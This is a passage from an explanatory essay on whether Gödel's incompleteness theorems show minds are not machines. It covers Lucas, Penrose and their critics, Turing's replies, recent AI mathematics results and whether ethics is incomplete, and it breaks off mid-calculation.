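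The logician George Boolos had a different worry, which Feferman (1995) quotes with approval in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*. Boolos thought it far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine. Saying only that a Turing machine can represent a mind leaves open how it does so. The disjunction is a theorem about K and F, and it becomes a claim about people only when someone has explained how K relates to them.

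Gödel was convinced that the first half is true and the second false. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), he thought minds differ from machines because they can find new axioms and develop new theories. He also thought that either half would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it is more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are absolutely undecidable truths, mathematics is not our creation, because a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures".

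The second of these inferences is weak. A programmer can write a program without knowing whether it will ever stop. If it does run forever, she may be unable to find any proof of this, yet nobody would conclude that someone else must have written it.

### Why Gödel could not prove the first half

The first half seems to follow directly. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, can prove it. Third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, can do the same for second-order arithmetic, and the series continues into set theory. A mathematician who accepts all these systems can prove more than any one of them, so K is not the same as any system in the series.

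But a machine that matches the mind need not correspond to a system in this series. Gödel proved only that F and K differ if the mind can prove that everything in F is true, because it can then also prove that F is consistent. This does not rule out a system that produces exactly what the mind can prove, if the mind cannot prove that system sound. Gödel described such a mind as a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning". It would notice that it could go beyond any system it understood, and would wrongly conclude that its powers were inexhaustible.

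The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a similar point against Lucas in his 1967 paper "God, the Devil, and Gödel". He argued that a person may be a machine without being able to know which one. A machine of this kind cannot prove both which machine it is and that everything it proves is true, for the reason Gödel gave. But it can lack one of these pieces of knowledge and still be a machine.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, explains why it would not help Lucas or Penrose if neuroscientists found out which machine the mind is. Someone who learned from brain scans that F describes her reasoning would be relying on observations, which are not available within F. A machine can learn from outside evidence that it is consistent, and a contradiction arises only if it can work this out by mathematical reasoning alone. Chalmers sees no reason to think that we could identify our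 own formal system by introspection.

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt made these possibilities precise using formal theories that combine arithmetic with axioms for truth and for what an idealised mind can know. In the theory that Koellner uses, this mind knows all the truths of first-order logic. If it knows A and knows "if A, then B", it knows B. Whatever it knows is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Koellner deliberately grants these very generous assumptions, because if they are not enough to show that the mind surpasses every machine, weaker ones will not be enough either.

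Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this theory. He also distinguished three versions of mechanism, which differ in how much the mind knows about itself. In the table, Fₑ is the output of Turing machine number e, "∃e" means "there is a machine e such that", and K before a bracket or "∃e" means "the mind knows that".

| Version of mechanism | In symbols | Is it consistent with the theory? |
|---|---|---|
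| Some machine has the same arithmetical output as the mind | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine has the same output as itself | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to have the same output as itself | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | No (Reinhardt) |

The second and third versions differ only in the order of two symbols, but the order matters. A person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Similarly, these axioms allow an idealised mind to know that it is a Turing machine without being able to know which one. Koellner suggests that people who thought they had refuted mechanism may have refuted only the third version.

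These results show that nobody can derive from these axioms that the mind is not a machine, but they do not show that it is one. The axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and Penrose assumed in their early arguments. Koellner says "seem" because neither of them listed all his assumptions. Anyone who wants to prove the first half of the disjunction must add a further principle or change the framework.

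### Penrose's first argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that mathematicians' ways of judging truth "are not simply rooted in the procedures of some specific formal system", as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes him. He reasoned that any algorithm they followed would have to be too complicated for them to check, since otherwise they could see that it was sound and so recognize a truth it could not establish. But mathematicians insist on reducing each step of a proof to something simple and obvious, rather than accepting results on the authority of obscure rules.

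The last point is true of proofs, but the process in the brain that finds and checks them need not be simple. A very complicated program could produce proofs in which every step is easy to follow.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded, more carefully, that mathematicians are not using a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. This is Gödel's conditional from 1951. Replying to nine commentaries on the book in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) observed that none of them had disputed this conclusion. The disagreement is about algorithms that are sound but that we cannot know to be sound.

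Penrose gave several reasons for rejecting this possibility. The first was that we can examine a formal system by looking at its axioms and rules one at a time. If F captures our reasoning, we must be able to see that its axioms are true, and we would hardly rely on rules that we found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". A general method can turn any such program into a system with axioms and rules, but the resulting rules may be as complicated as the program, in which case nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

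In his 1996 reply, Penrose conceded that an algorithm of this kind is logically possible but argued that its existence is very improbable. It would have to correctly answer questions that standard set theory cannot settle, and natural selection could not have produced such an algorithm, because no such question can have affected our remote ancestors' survival. He thought that selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which is not computational. But a mechanist can give the same explanation with a general capacity that is computational. Our ancestors did not play chess either, and nobody concludes from this that chess players need a non-computational ability.

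Penrose also considered robots that learn to do mathematics. The finished robot might be too complicated for anyone to understand, but its builders would know the learning procedures that produced it. He argued that one could in principle use these procedures to construct the formal system that describes the robot's mathematical output. Even if this is right, the builders might know all the system's rules and still be unable to tell whether it was sound, that is, whether the rules lead only to truths.

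### Feferman's objections

Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible. He pointed out that mathematicians do not find proofs by mechanically generating them until they reach the right one. They use insight and rules of thumb, and a machine could at best check the result. But he thought Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem added nothing to this case.

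Feferman also found several technical errors in the book. For example, Penrose claimed that if a system F is consistent, it remains consistent whether one adds its Gödel sentence or the negation of that sentence. Adding the negation does preserve consistency, but adding the sentence itself may not. Let F be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. F is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Adding the Gödel sentence of F lets one prove that F is consistent, and therefore that Peano arithmetic, which is part of F, is consistent. This contradicts the false axiom. Penrose accepted Feferman's technical corrections, and Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves undermine the argument.

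Feferman's philosophical objection concerned how we know a system is sound. Penrose believed that we understand what the axioms of set theory are about and can see that they are true. Feferman replied that the existence of a definite totality of infinite sets is highly problematic, and that there are other ways to justify confidence in a system. Proof theorists can often show that a system is consistent if another, less questionable one is. This method can apparently justify, on the basis of Peano arithmetic, all the mathematics that scientists use.

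Penrose answered that his argument does not need infinite sets, only statements that a particular computation never halts, which he called P-sentences. Almost everyone agrees that such a statement is either true or false. This reply deals with the objection about sets. But the mechanist mainly asked how people could recognise that whatever system describes their own reasoning is sound, and P-sentences do not make this any easier.

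### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to examine F and find it sound. Penrose considered it the central new argument of the book, and was surprised that only Chalmers discussed it in detail. Chalmers thought that Penrose had buried it too deeply for most readers to notice. It uses the phrase "I am F" as shorthand for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that are accessible to me". In the version Penrose gave in 1996, a mathematician reasons as follows:

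1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof lead only to truths, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F. On the same supposition this statement is true, and adding a truth to a sound system gives another sound system. So F′ is sound.
4. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived this sentence from the supposition that I am F. If F captures all my reasoning, then F together with that supposition, which is F′, must be able to derive it too.
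6. F′ therefore both can and cannot prove its Gödel sentence. So I am not F, and since F could have been any formal system, I am not equivalent to any of them.

This seems to avoid Benacerraf's objection, because the mathematician does not claim to know which machine she is. She considers one machine after another and rejects each because of what would follow if she were that machine. She infers that F is sound from her confidence in her own reasoning, so she does not need to analyse F. Chalmers judged the argument to be free of the obvious flaws in Lucas's argument and in Penrose's earlier ones.

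In his own version, Chalmers supposes "I know that I am F" and concludes only that I could never know this. He thought even this conclusion would threaten artificial intelligence, because it would rule out discovering by experiment that a certain system describes us. Penrose insisted that the weaker supposition "I am F" is enough, and that the argument therefore rules out our being any system we could know about, whether or not we ever came to believe we were it.

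### Can we know that our own reasoning is sound?

Chalmers objected mainly to the second step, where the mathematician relies on the soundness of her own methods. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he argued that complete confidence in one's own consistency leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a machine.

Suppose a reasoner knows elementary arithmetic and can think about her own beliefs. She knows that she can draw simple logical inferences. When she can assert something, she can also assert that she believes it, and she knows this about herself. She is also certain that she believes no contradiction. Gödel's technique of diagonalisation gives a sentence G that she can prove equivalent to "I do not believe G".

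She can now reason that if she believed G, she would believe that she believes it. Because of the equivalence, she would also believe that she does not believe it, and her beliefs would be contradictory. She is certain that they are not, so she concludes that she does not believe G. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so she now believes G, and therefore also believes that she believes it. This contradicts her conclusion that she does not believe G, so her certainty that her beliefs were consistent has led her to hold contradictory ones.

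This reasoning does not assume that she is a computer. The contradiction appears without the supposition "I am F", so Chalmers concluded that Penrose was wrong to blame it for the contradiction in his own argument. We may well be sound, but we cannot know it with the unassailable certainty that Penrose requires.

Penrose replied that this reasoning requires beliefs of unrestricted kinds, while his argument needs only P-sentences. He described a system, B, that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. B may privately reflect that all its assertions are true. The troublesome sentence "B does not believe this" is not a P-sentence, so B never has to assert it, and no contradiction arises. A reasoner can therefore trust itself completely if it limits what it asserts.

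The example works, but B is not a machine, because it solves the halting problem. Penrose's restriction to P-sentences does not protect a machine from contradiction. A program could search for a counterexample to the claim "this machine never outputs a false P-sentence", so that claim is itself a P-sentence. The machine's Gödel sentence is one too. A machine that knew its own program and trusted itself completely would therefore still end in contradiction.

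So a non-computational mind can safely trust its own mathematics completely, but a machine that knows which machine it is cannot. Penrose assumes that we are entitled to such trust. We are entitled to it only if we are not machines, which is what his argument is supposed to show.

Penrose warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding" would collapse. Chalmers did not claim that it is unsound. A mathematician can have excellent reasons to trust each method she uses, and can correct the mistakes she finds, without a proof that everything she could ever come to accept is true.

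### Koellner's analysis

Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that if someone could clear up paradoxes of this kind, about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". Penrose's second argument is a good test of this hope because it uses such concepts. F′ contains a statement about what the mathematician can prove, and she then reasons about whether the statements of F′ are true and whether she can prove them.

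Logicians usually avoid paradox by applying "true" only to statements that do not contain the word. The theory in which Reinhardt and Carlson obtained their results has this restriction. Penrose's argument requires a type-free notion of truth, which also applies to statements about truth. Without further precautions, such a notion leads to the liar paradox, in which the sentence "this sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not.

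Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore reconstructed the argument in a theory called DTK, which extends a theory of truth by Feferman, Penrose's critic, with axioms about what an idealised mind can know. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain how DTK avoids paradox. The theory separates determinate statements, which are true or false, from indeterminate ones such as the liar sentence. One may infer from a proof of a statement that the statement is true, or that the mind knows it, only if the statement is determinate, as all statements of arithmetic are.

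Koellner found that Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but that Penrose's argument is invalid there. The argument twice moves from a proof of an indeterminate statement to the claim that the statement is true or known. Koellner also proved that, if DTK is correct about arithmetic, nobody can prove or refute either half of the disjunction in it. Strengthening the principles about what the mind can know does not change this, and he gave reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either. DTK therefore deals with the paradoxes but does not provide the clear proof that Gödel expected to follow.

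### Attempts to repair the argument

Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He showed that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of Penrose's argument. He found a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument against mechanism, but he considered that argument intuitively implausible.

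Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan are more sympathetic. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), they argued that the two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if the formulas are interpreted as being about arithmetic, though they did not claim that this makes the argument fully conclusive. In a 2024 paper, they proved that, in DTK, if a formal system proves exactly the arithmetical statements that the mind can know, then there is a determinate statement outside pure arithmetic that the mind can know and the system cannot derive. They infer that no machine matches the mind on both arithmetical statements and determinate statements outside pure arithmetic.

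This does not contradict Koellner, who asked only about arithmetic. Corradini and Galvan point out that their theorem allows for a machine that proves arithmetical statements no human could ever know. In that case, people could not know whether the machine was consistent. Because the theorem leaves open whether the machine might be the better mathematician, it gives little support to Penrose's view that human insight surpasses computation.

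*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) restates the argument in terms of Turing machines. In a preliminary version, which the paper distinguishes from Penrose's own, an experimenter tells a human subject that a certain machine computes all the subject's answers. The subject appeals to the machine's Gödel sentence, and the experimenter asks whether the subject actually prints that sentence. This is a good question, because if the machine computes the subject's answers, the subject will print the sentence only if the machine does. The paper then repairs the argument, and the new version is close to Penrose's second argument.

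*Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) raises a problem about moving from real mathematicians to ideal ones. Penrose admitted that real mathematicians make mistakes but stressed that they can correct them. He asked how purely computational beings could strive for, and come close to, an ideal beyond computation.

A simple program can do this. It answers "runs forever" for every program it is given, while running each of them in the background. Whenever one stops, it changes that answer to "halts". It changes each answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct. Together, its final answers solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The program is still an ordinary algorithm, because it never indicates that an answer is final, and nobody watching it can always tell. So even if a mathematician with all her mistakes corrected would surpass every machine,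 it would not follow that an actual mathematician does. The 2020 paper concludes that Gödel's disjunction loses its meaning if the idealisation itself brings in the non-computability, and it proposes a version of the incompleteness theorems for systems that may retract their assertions.

### Non-computable physics

Penrose thinks that actual brains do something no computer can, so he needs a physical process that no computer can simulate. He thinks present-day physics does not supply one, and he expects it from a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with the physics of large objects. He suggests that the process involves quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and he thinks it gives rise to consciousness. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply to a later talk by Penrose, Scott Aaronson lists the usual ingredients as "Gödel, quantum gravity, microtubules,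 uncomputability".

The evidence for this proposal is thin. Penrose conceded in 1996 that the theory had yet to be discovered, and that no experiment could directly show whether the physical world is computable. One would have to confirm the theory in other ways and then prove mathematically that it is non-computable, much as physicists call Newton's mechanics deterministic because of its equations. Quantum effects in microtubules would therefore not be enough, since existing quantum mechanics might explain them. Feferman, who disclaimed expertise in physics, called the project "quixotic". Chalmers said that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness than why computation should. Penrose said that he had other motives for his physical proposals, but his main reason for believing that the brain does anything non-computable was the argument from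 Gödel's theorem.

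## Can a machine be intelligent despite these limits?

Whatever program a machine runs, there are yes-or-no questions about programs that it answers wrongly or never answers. Lucas and Penrose tried to prove that people are free of such limits. Someone who thinks they failed could still argue that nothing with these limits can be intelligent. Turing, who proved one of the theorems, discussed this argument several times between 1947 and about 1951, and in 1950 he named it "the mathematical objection". He thought people who made it were confusing intelligence with infallibility.

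### Turing's reply to the mathematical objection

Turing first answered the objection in a February 1947 lecture about the computer he was designing. The text is in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004). For certain logical systems, no machine can sort all formulas into provable and unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician with the same task would look for new methods of proof and so should eventually reach a decision about any formula.

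Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. We could let it answer every time and accept that some of its answers will be wrong, just as we give a mathematician another chance when he blunders while trying out new methods. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and he thought that several mathematical theorems nearly amounted to this claim.

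Turing's conclusion is a little too strong. The theorems rule out a machine that always answers and is always right. A machine that gives no answer when it has no proof can be infallible, and it may still settle many difficult questions. Allowing a machine to make mistakes does not remove the limit either. A program that answers every question about halting must be wrong infinitely often, because if it made only finitely many mistakes, we could add a list of corrections and solve the halting problem. But Turing was right that the comparison between machine and mathematician was unfair, because the mathematician was allowed to guess and the machine was not. The comparison also depended on the unargued assumption that the mathematician's search always succeeds.

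Turing returned to the objection in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper discusses the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator can describe a machine and ask, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" If the machine described is related in a certain simple way to the one answering, the answer will be wrong or will never come.

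Turing's short reply was that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He did not think this was enough, because when a machine answers its critical question, we know the answer is wrong and feel superior. But he did not make much of this feeling, because people often give wrong answers too. And a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once, since others may be cleverer than that person.

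Lucas replied to the second reason that he only needs to beat each machine as the mechanist names it. But a second machine can also beat the named one, by correctly answering the question that defeats it, so beating a given machine is not unique to minds. Lucas must show that a person can beat every machine that anyone could name, an ability Putnam questioned.

Turing also thought that mistakes and originality have a common source. In a radio talk of about 1951, he said that a mathematician cannot discover entirely new methods without risking mistakes. Copeland connects this with Turing's wartime work on the bombe, a codebreaking machine. Turing would have known from experience that rules of thumb make a search much faster but give some incorrect results.

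### Exact rules and false statements

A machine that follows exact rules can still make mistakes. In 1950 Turing distinguished two kinds. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An abstract machine cannot make such errors, by definition. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the output, and it can occur only if somebody has given the output a meaning. A machine that prints "0 = 1" all day may be working perfectly. In Turing's more realistic example, a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations will sometimes reach a false one even though it has applied its method correctly.

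We can describe a machine at two levels. At the lower level, its program passes from one state to the next according to its rules, and a record of these steps is a correct calculation. At the higher level, the machine makes assertions that may be about arithmetic, the weather, or right and wrong. Correct calculation at the lower level does not make these assertions true, or even consistent with one another.

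Lucas's first premise, that every machine corresponds to a formal system, does not account for this difference. It fits a machine that prints the theorems of Peano arithmetic, because each statement it prints follows from the axioms. One can still construct a formal system from any other program by taking everything it would ever assert as an axiom. But if two of those assertions contradict each other, the system proves every statement, so it cannot be used to predict what the program will assert.

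Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show how much the two levels can differ. A language model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Every step is arithmetic, but the model can still call a number prime in one conversation and composite in another. If it does, Gödel's theorems do not apply to its assertions as a whole, because the theorems cover only consistent systems. Unlike an inconsistent formal system, the model will not assert everything, because it does not derive its sentences from one another. Lucas thought people differ from inconsistent machines because they are selective and give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it, but a program can do this too.

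Inconsistency does not let a program escape Turing's theorem. No language model can correctly answer every question about halting, whether or not its answers agree with each other. The point about inconsistency shows only that the fact that a model runs an algorithm does not imply that there is a true Gödel sentence it can never assert. The model might assert any sentence, though it may not have a good reason to.

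### Machines that learn

A machine can also change the methods it started with. In the 1947 lecture, Turing imagined a computer that could alter its own instructions. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, and the machine might be getting the results its designers wanted by a much more efficient method. He compared it to a pupil who has learnt much from his master but added much more by his own work, and he felt we would have to call such a machine intelligent. Since even mathematicians add little to the body of knowledge after long training, he did not expect the machine to manage alone and thought that it too should have contact with people.

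Copeland suggests that Turing may have regarded learning as the final answer to the mathematical objection. Each time a machine learns a better method, from a teacher or by itself, it becomes in effect a different Turing machine, which can prove more.

How much this achieves depends on where the changes come from. If the original program determines all of them, the program and its later versions together carry out one algorithm, and the theorems apply to it as to any other. If the changes come from teachers or from observation, the original program does not settle what the machine will eventually assert, so nobody can write down its Gödel sentence in advance. The machine still has limits at every stage, but those limits can change. Human mathematicians also learn from other people and from the world, so allowing machines to do the same does not give them special treatment.

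Some machines also withdraw earlier assertions. Gödel's first theorem requires axioms that an algorithm can list, and there may be no algorithm that lists the statements such a machine will never withdraw. One example is the program, mentioned in connection with Penrose, that answers "runs forever" until it sees another program stop.

### Turing's sequences of stronger systems

Turing had already studied how far one can get by adding axioms in his doctoral thesis, written at Princeton under Church and published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. Copeland explains that Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making spontaneous judgements that do not result from conscious reasoning, which Turing described as "often but by no means invariably correct". Ingenuity consists of arranging the steps of an argument so that each needs only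 an intuition that nobody could seriously doubt.

In a formal system, we need intuition only to accept the axioms and rules. In principle, we don't need ingenuity to find a proof, because a machine can generate all the proofs one by one until it reaches the one we want. In Turing's words, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". But Gödel's theorem shows that no fixed set of rules can replace intuition in the same way. Turing therefore asked whether mathematicians could at least restrict their use of intuition to a single kind of judgement.

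Turing considered series of systems that continue through the transfinite ordinals, similar to the series a mechanist builds in reply to Lucas. Each stage has a label meant to stand for an ordinal number. In Turing's versions, a person needs intuition only to judge whether a given label does stand for an ordinal.

Turing proved that the systems in one of these series together prove every true statement of the form "for every whole number x, f(x) = 0", where f belongs to a large class of easily calculated functions. Goldbach's conjecture and Gödel sentences can both be written in this form. The series as a whole therefore proves the kind of truth that Gödel showed each single system must leave unproved.

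Turing himself called the theorem "completely useless" for producing proofs, although it looks like a way around incompleteness. His example was Fermat's last theorem, then unproved. If it is true, one of the systems proves it, but to use that system we would have to accept that a certain label stands for an ordinal, which in effect assumes Fermat's theorem.

The trick is easier to see in a later form of the argument. We construct a label that contains a program for testing the statement on 0, 1, 2 and so on. As long as no counterexample appears, the program builds an ordinary stage of the series. If one appeared, the label would refer to itself and would not stand for any ordinal. So the label stands for an ordinal exactly when the statement is true, and recognising that it does is as hard as recognising that the statement is true.

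Turing also proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a label is legitimate. If we use only labels that some algorithm certifies as legitimate, all the systems we reach are parts of one larger formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence and is therefore incomplete too.

Turing conjectured that his series would also prove all true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that f(x, y) = 0". The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes has this form. Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962. He also showed that a series which uses a stronger principle to get from one stage to the next proves every truth of elementary number theory, but here too the difficulty is knowing which labels to trust.

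The thesis also introduced oracle machines, which are Turing machines with an added device, the oracle, that answers some class of questions no Turing machine can decide. Turing found that his earlier proof still works for them, so no oracle machine can answer every question of the corresponding kind about machines with the same oracle. Copeland points out that this is awkward for Lucas and Penrose, because if the mathematical objection proved that minds are not Turing machines, it would also prove that they are not oracle machines. It is unclear what scientific account of the mind would then remain. Penrose accepts that his argument also applies to oracle machines.

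Turing wrote to the mathematician Max Newman that one can "approximate 'truth' by 'provability'" as closely as one likes by choosing a suitable machine, and that the choice involves intuition. But intuition in his sense is fallible, and a program can also make fallible judgements. It can adopt a plausible axiom, work out some consequences and drop the axiom if they lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians did much the same with Frege's system, which they trusted until Russell found a contradiction in it. Neither programs nor mathematicians can be certain of choosing correctly.

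### What machines have done in mathematics

Computers have checked proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Natarajan Shankar checked a proof of the first theorem in 1986 with the Boyer–Moore theorem prover. Russell O'Connor published another checked proof of it in 2005, using the program Coq, and Lawrence Paulson published checked proofs of both theorems in 2014, using Isabelle. People planned these proofs and computers verified the steps, so the machines did not discover them. But O'Connor's work includes a proof in Coq's logic that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which implies that the Gödel sentence for Peano arithmetic is true. A machine that uses Coq's logic can therefore establish the sentence that, on Lucas's account, a person can see to be true but a machine limited to Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

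More recently, AI systems have begun to find difficult proofs themselves. In July 2025, an experimental language model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in an internal test under competition conditions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former winners graded the proofs, and the model's score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. Prediction markets had put the chance of such a result by the end of the year at less than 20 per cent.

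AI systems also improved quickly on research-level problems. In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark. The best AI system at the time solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems, but scores rose steeply after that. By October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI said that performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, meaning scores were too high to show further progress.

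On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it has not released. They mostly concern open problems, which, unlike benchmark problems, have no known answers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

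Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of this. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that it did not publish the prompts. An independent group of mathematicians advised the company on the release but has not endorsed the findings. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). This check is strong evidence that the reasoning is valid, but it does not show that a result is new or important. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

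These corrections fit Turing's picture of a fallible machine quite well. The model produces proofs, some of them wrong, and people or other programs find the mistakes. Lean's logic is a formal system with a Gödel sentence. If the logic is consistent, a machine or human mathematician that accepts only what Lean has checked will never accept that sentence.

### Actual machines and idealised minds

The theorems never implied that machines would remain behind human mathematicians in research. Few problems that mathematicians work on resemble Gödel sentences. Almost every proof they publish could be written out in standard set theory, and a machine with unlimited time can generate all the proofs of set theory. The enormous length of that search held machines back. In Turing's terms, they had patience but lacked ingenuity, and the recent results are good evidence that they are acquiring it.

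However, no such result can refute a claim about idealised minds. AI systems and people have each proved only a finite number of theorems, while Gödel's disjunction and Lucas's argument concern what an ideal mathematician could prove with unlimited time. Finite lists of proofs do not settle this. Lucas also accepted from the start that a machine could simulate any particular piece of intelligent behaviour, so he could accept all the new proofs without changing his mind. Poor results would not have helped his case much either, because the failure of some programs shows little about what others could do.

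Evidence could more easily weaken Penrose's position. He believed that mathematicians have a non-computational understanding, and that natural selection favoured this capacity because it was useful. If he is right, we might expect it to give people some lasting advantage in ordinary mathematical research, where understanding seems to matter most. He could reply that the models depend on what people have written, or that the advantage lies in problems nobody has tried yet. But if machines solve open problems in most areas of mathematics, it will become harder to say what this understanding contributes that computation cannot.

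## Is ethics incomplete in the way arithmetic is?

Lucas and Penrose argued about mathematics, so anyone who wants a conclusion about morality has to infer it from their conclusions about minds. Elad Uzan's 2025 Aeon essay, "The incompleteness of ethics", applies Gödel's theorem to ethics directly. Boston Review lists Uzan as a research fellow in philosophy at Corpus Christi College, Oxford.

Uzan begins by comparing ethics with physics, in an opening that (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have* reprints. Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations are compact postulates from which physicists derive a wide range of predictions, and he thinks ethical theories have a similar structure. A consequentialist starts from the principle that actions should maximise wellbeing, and a deontologist from the principle that actions must respect duties or rights. Both then reason from their principles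 to particular cases. AI can help with this reasoning, but Uzan says it applies existing principles and does not generate new ones. He then asks whether there could be "true ethical propositions that no machine, no matter how advanced, can ever prove", and argues that Gödel's result has deep consequences for ethics. Aeon's subtitle gives the conclusion as "deciding what is right will always be our burden".

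To get from Gödel's theorem to that conclusion, one needs an argument along these lines:

1. A machine that reasons about ethics derives its verdicts from moral axioms.
2. The axioms and rules it uses form a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem.
3. So there is a truth that the system cannot prove.
4. This truth is a moral one.
5. People can recognise it, so they must make the decision themselves.

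The last step is Lucas's claim again, and Putnam's objection applies to it. The first step does not fit language models, which do not derive their sentences from axioms. But a programmer could build a machine that derives its sentences that way, and the argument would then depend on the second and fourth steps.

Gödel's theorem does not establish the fourth step. The Gödel sentence of a moral theory, like any other Gödel sentence, is a statement about whole numbers. Suppose a theory proves that lying is wrong, and let G be its Gödel sentence. The theory cannot prove "lying is wrong and G", which mentions lying, but only because it cannot prove G.

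### Does an ethical theory meet the theorem's conditions?

Gödel's theorem applies only to formal systems, and the theories in ethics books are not formal. "Maximise wellbeing" leaves open whose wellbeing counts, how to measure it and how to compare one person's with another's. No algorithm could check a derivation from this principle until somebody had settled these questions.

The subject of ethics does not prevent anyone from writing axioms for it. *Gödel's Theorem*, an online introduction, mentions axiom systems for kinship networks, whose consequences follow just from the rule that everyone has two parents, one of each sex. One could write equally exact axioms about promises. But Uzan writes that moral judgement draws on intuition, historical awareness and context, "qualities that resist formalisation". If he is right, there is no formal system of ethics for Gödel's theorem to apply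 to. The theorem could still apply to whatever system programmers put into a machine. That system would leave out the parts of ethics that resist formalisation, whether or not Gödel's theorem were true.

The theorem also requires axioms that an algorithm can list. A code with a dozen principles meets this requirement, because a program can print them. An infinite list does too if it follows a pattern, such as one axiom for each possible number of people affected. It is less clear whether case law does, because judges use their judgement when they add to it, and nobody has an algorithm that generates their future decisions.

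Adding axioms does not protect a system from incompleteness as long as an algorithm can list them all. *Why are simple ethical laws unlikely to be true (NKS)?*, a forum post, quotes the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's doubts about governing AI by simple principles such as utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Wolfram connects these doubts with Gödel's theorem. Simple principles may well be inadequate, but the theorem is no reason to prefer a longer code, because it applies to ten thousand rules as much as to three.

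Consistency is a harder condition to assess. Anyone who argues that ethics is incomplete must assume that its principles do not contradict one another, and people who believe that duties can unavoidably conflict may not accept this.

Most moral codes do not meet the condition about arithmetic. The Ten Commandments, for example, do not include a theory of addition and multiplication. One can add such a theory, on the grounds that a moral agent sometimes has to count the people a decision affects. The combined system is then incomplete, but adding arithmetic to a formal theory of another subject, such as cookery, would make that theory incomplete too.

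Some writers try to reach Gödel's result in a different way. *The Downfall of the Therapeutic*, an essay in the magazine *Comment*, argues that ethics is "a self-referential project", because any account of what human beings ought to do assumes something about human nature. Gödel's proof relies on a different kind of self-reference, in which a system uses arithmetic to express facts about its own proofs. A doctor who studies the human body also has one, but this does not make anatomy incomplete.

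### A utilitarian theory with real numbers

Utilitarians do calculate, so their theory seems the likeliest to contain enough arithmetic. Suppose a doctor can offer a patient surgery or a drug, and that only this patient's wellbeing is at stake. Surgery succeeds with probability 0.6. The patient's wellbeing will be 10 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails. The drug will give her a wellbeing of 7 for certain. The expected wellbeing from surgery, which is the average weighted by probability, is

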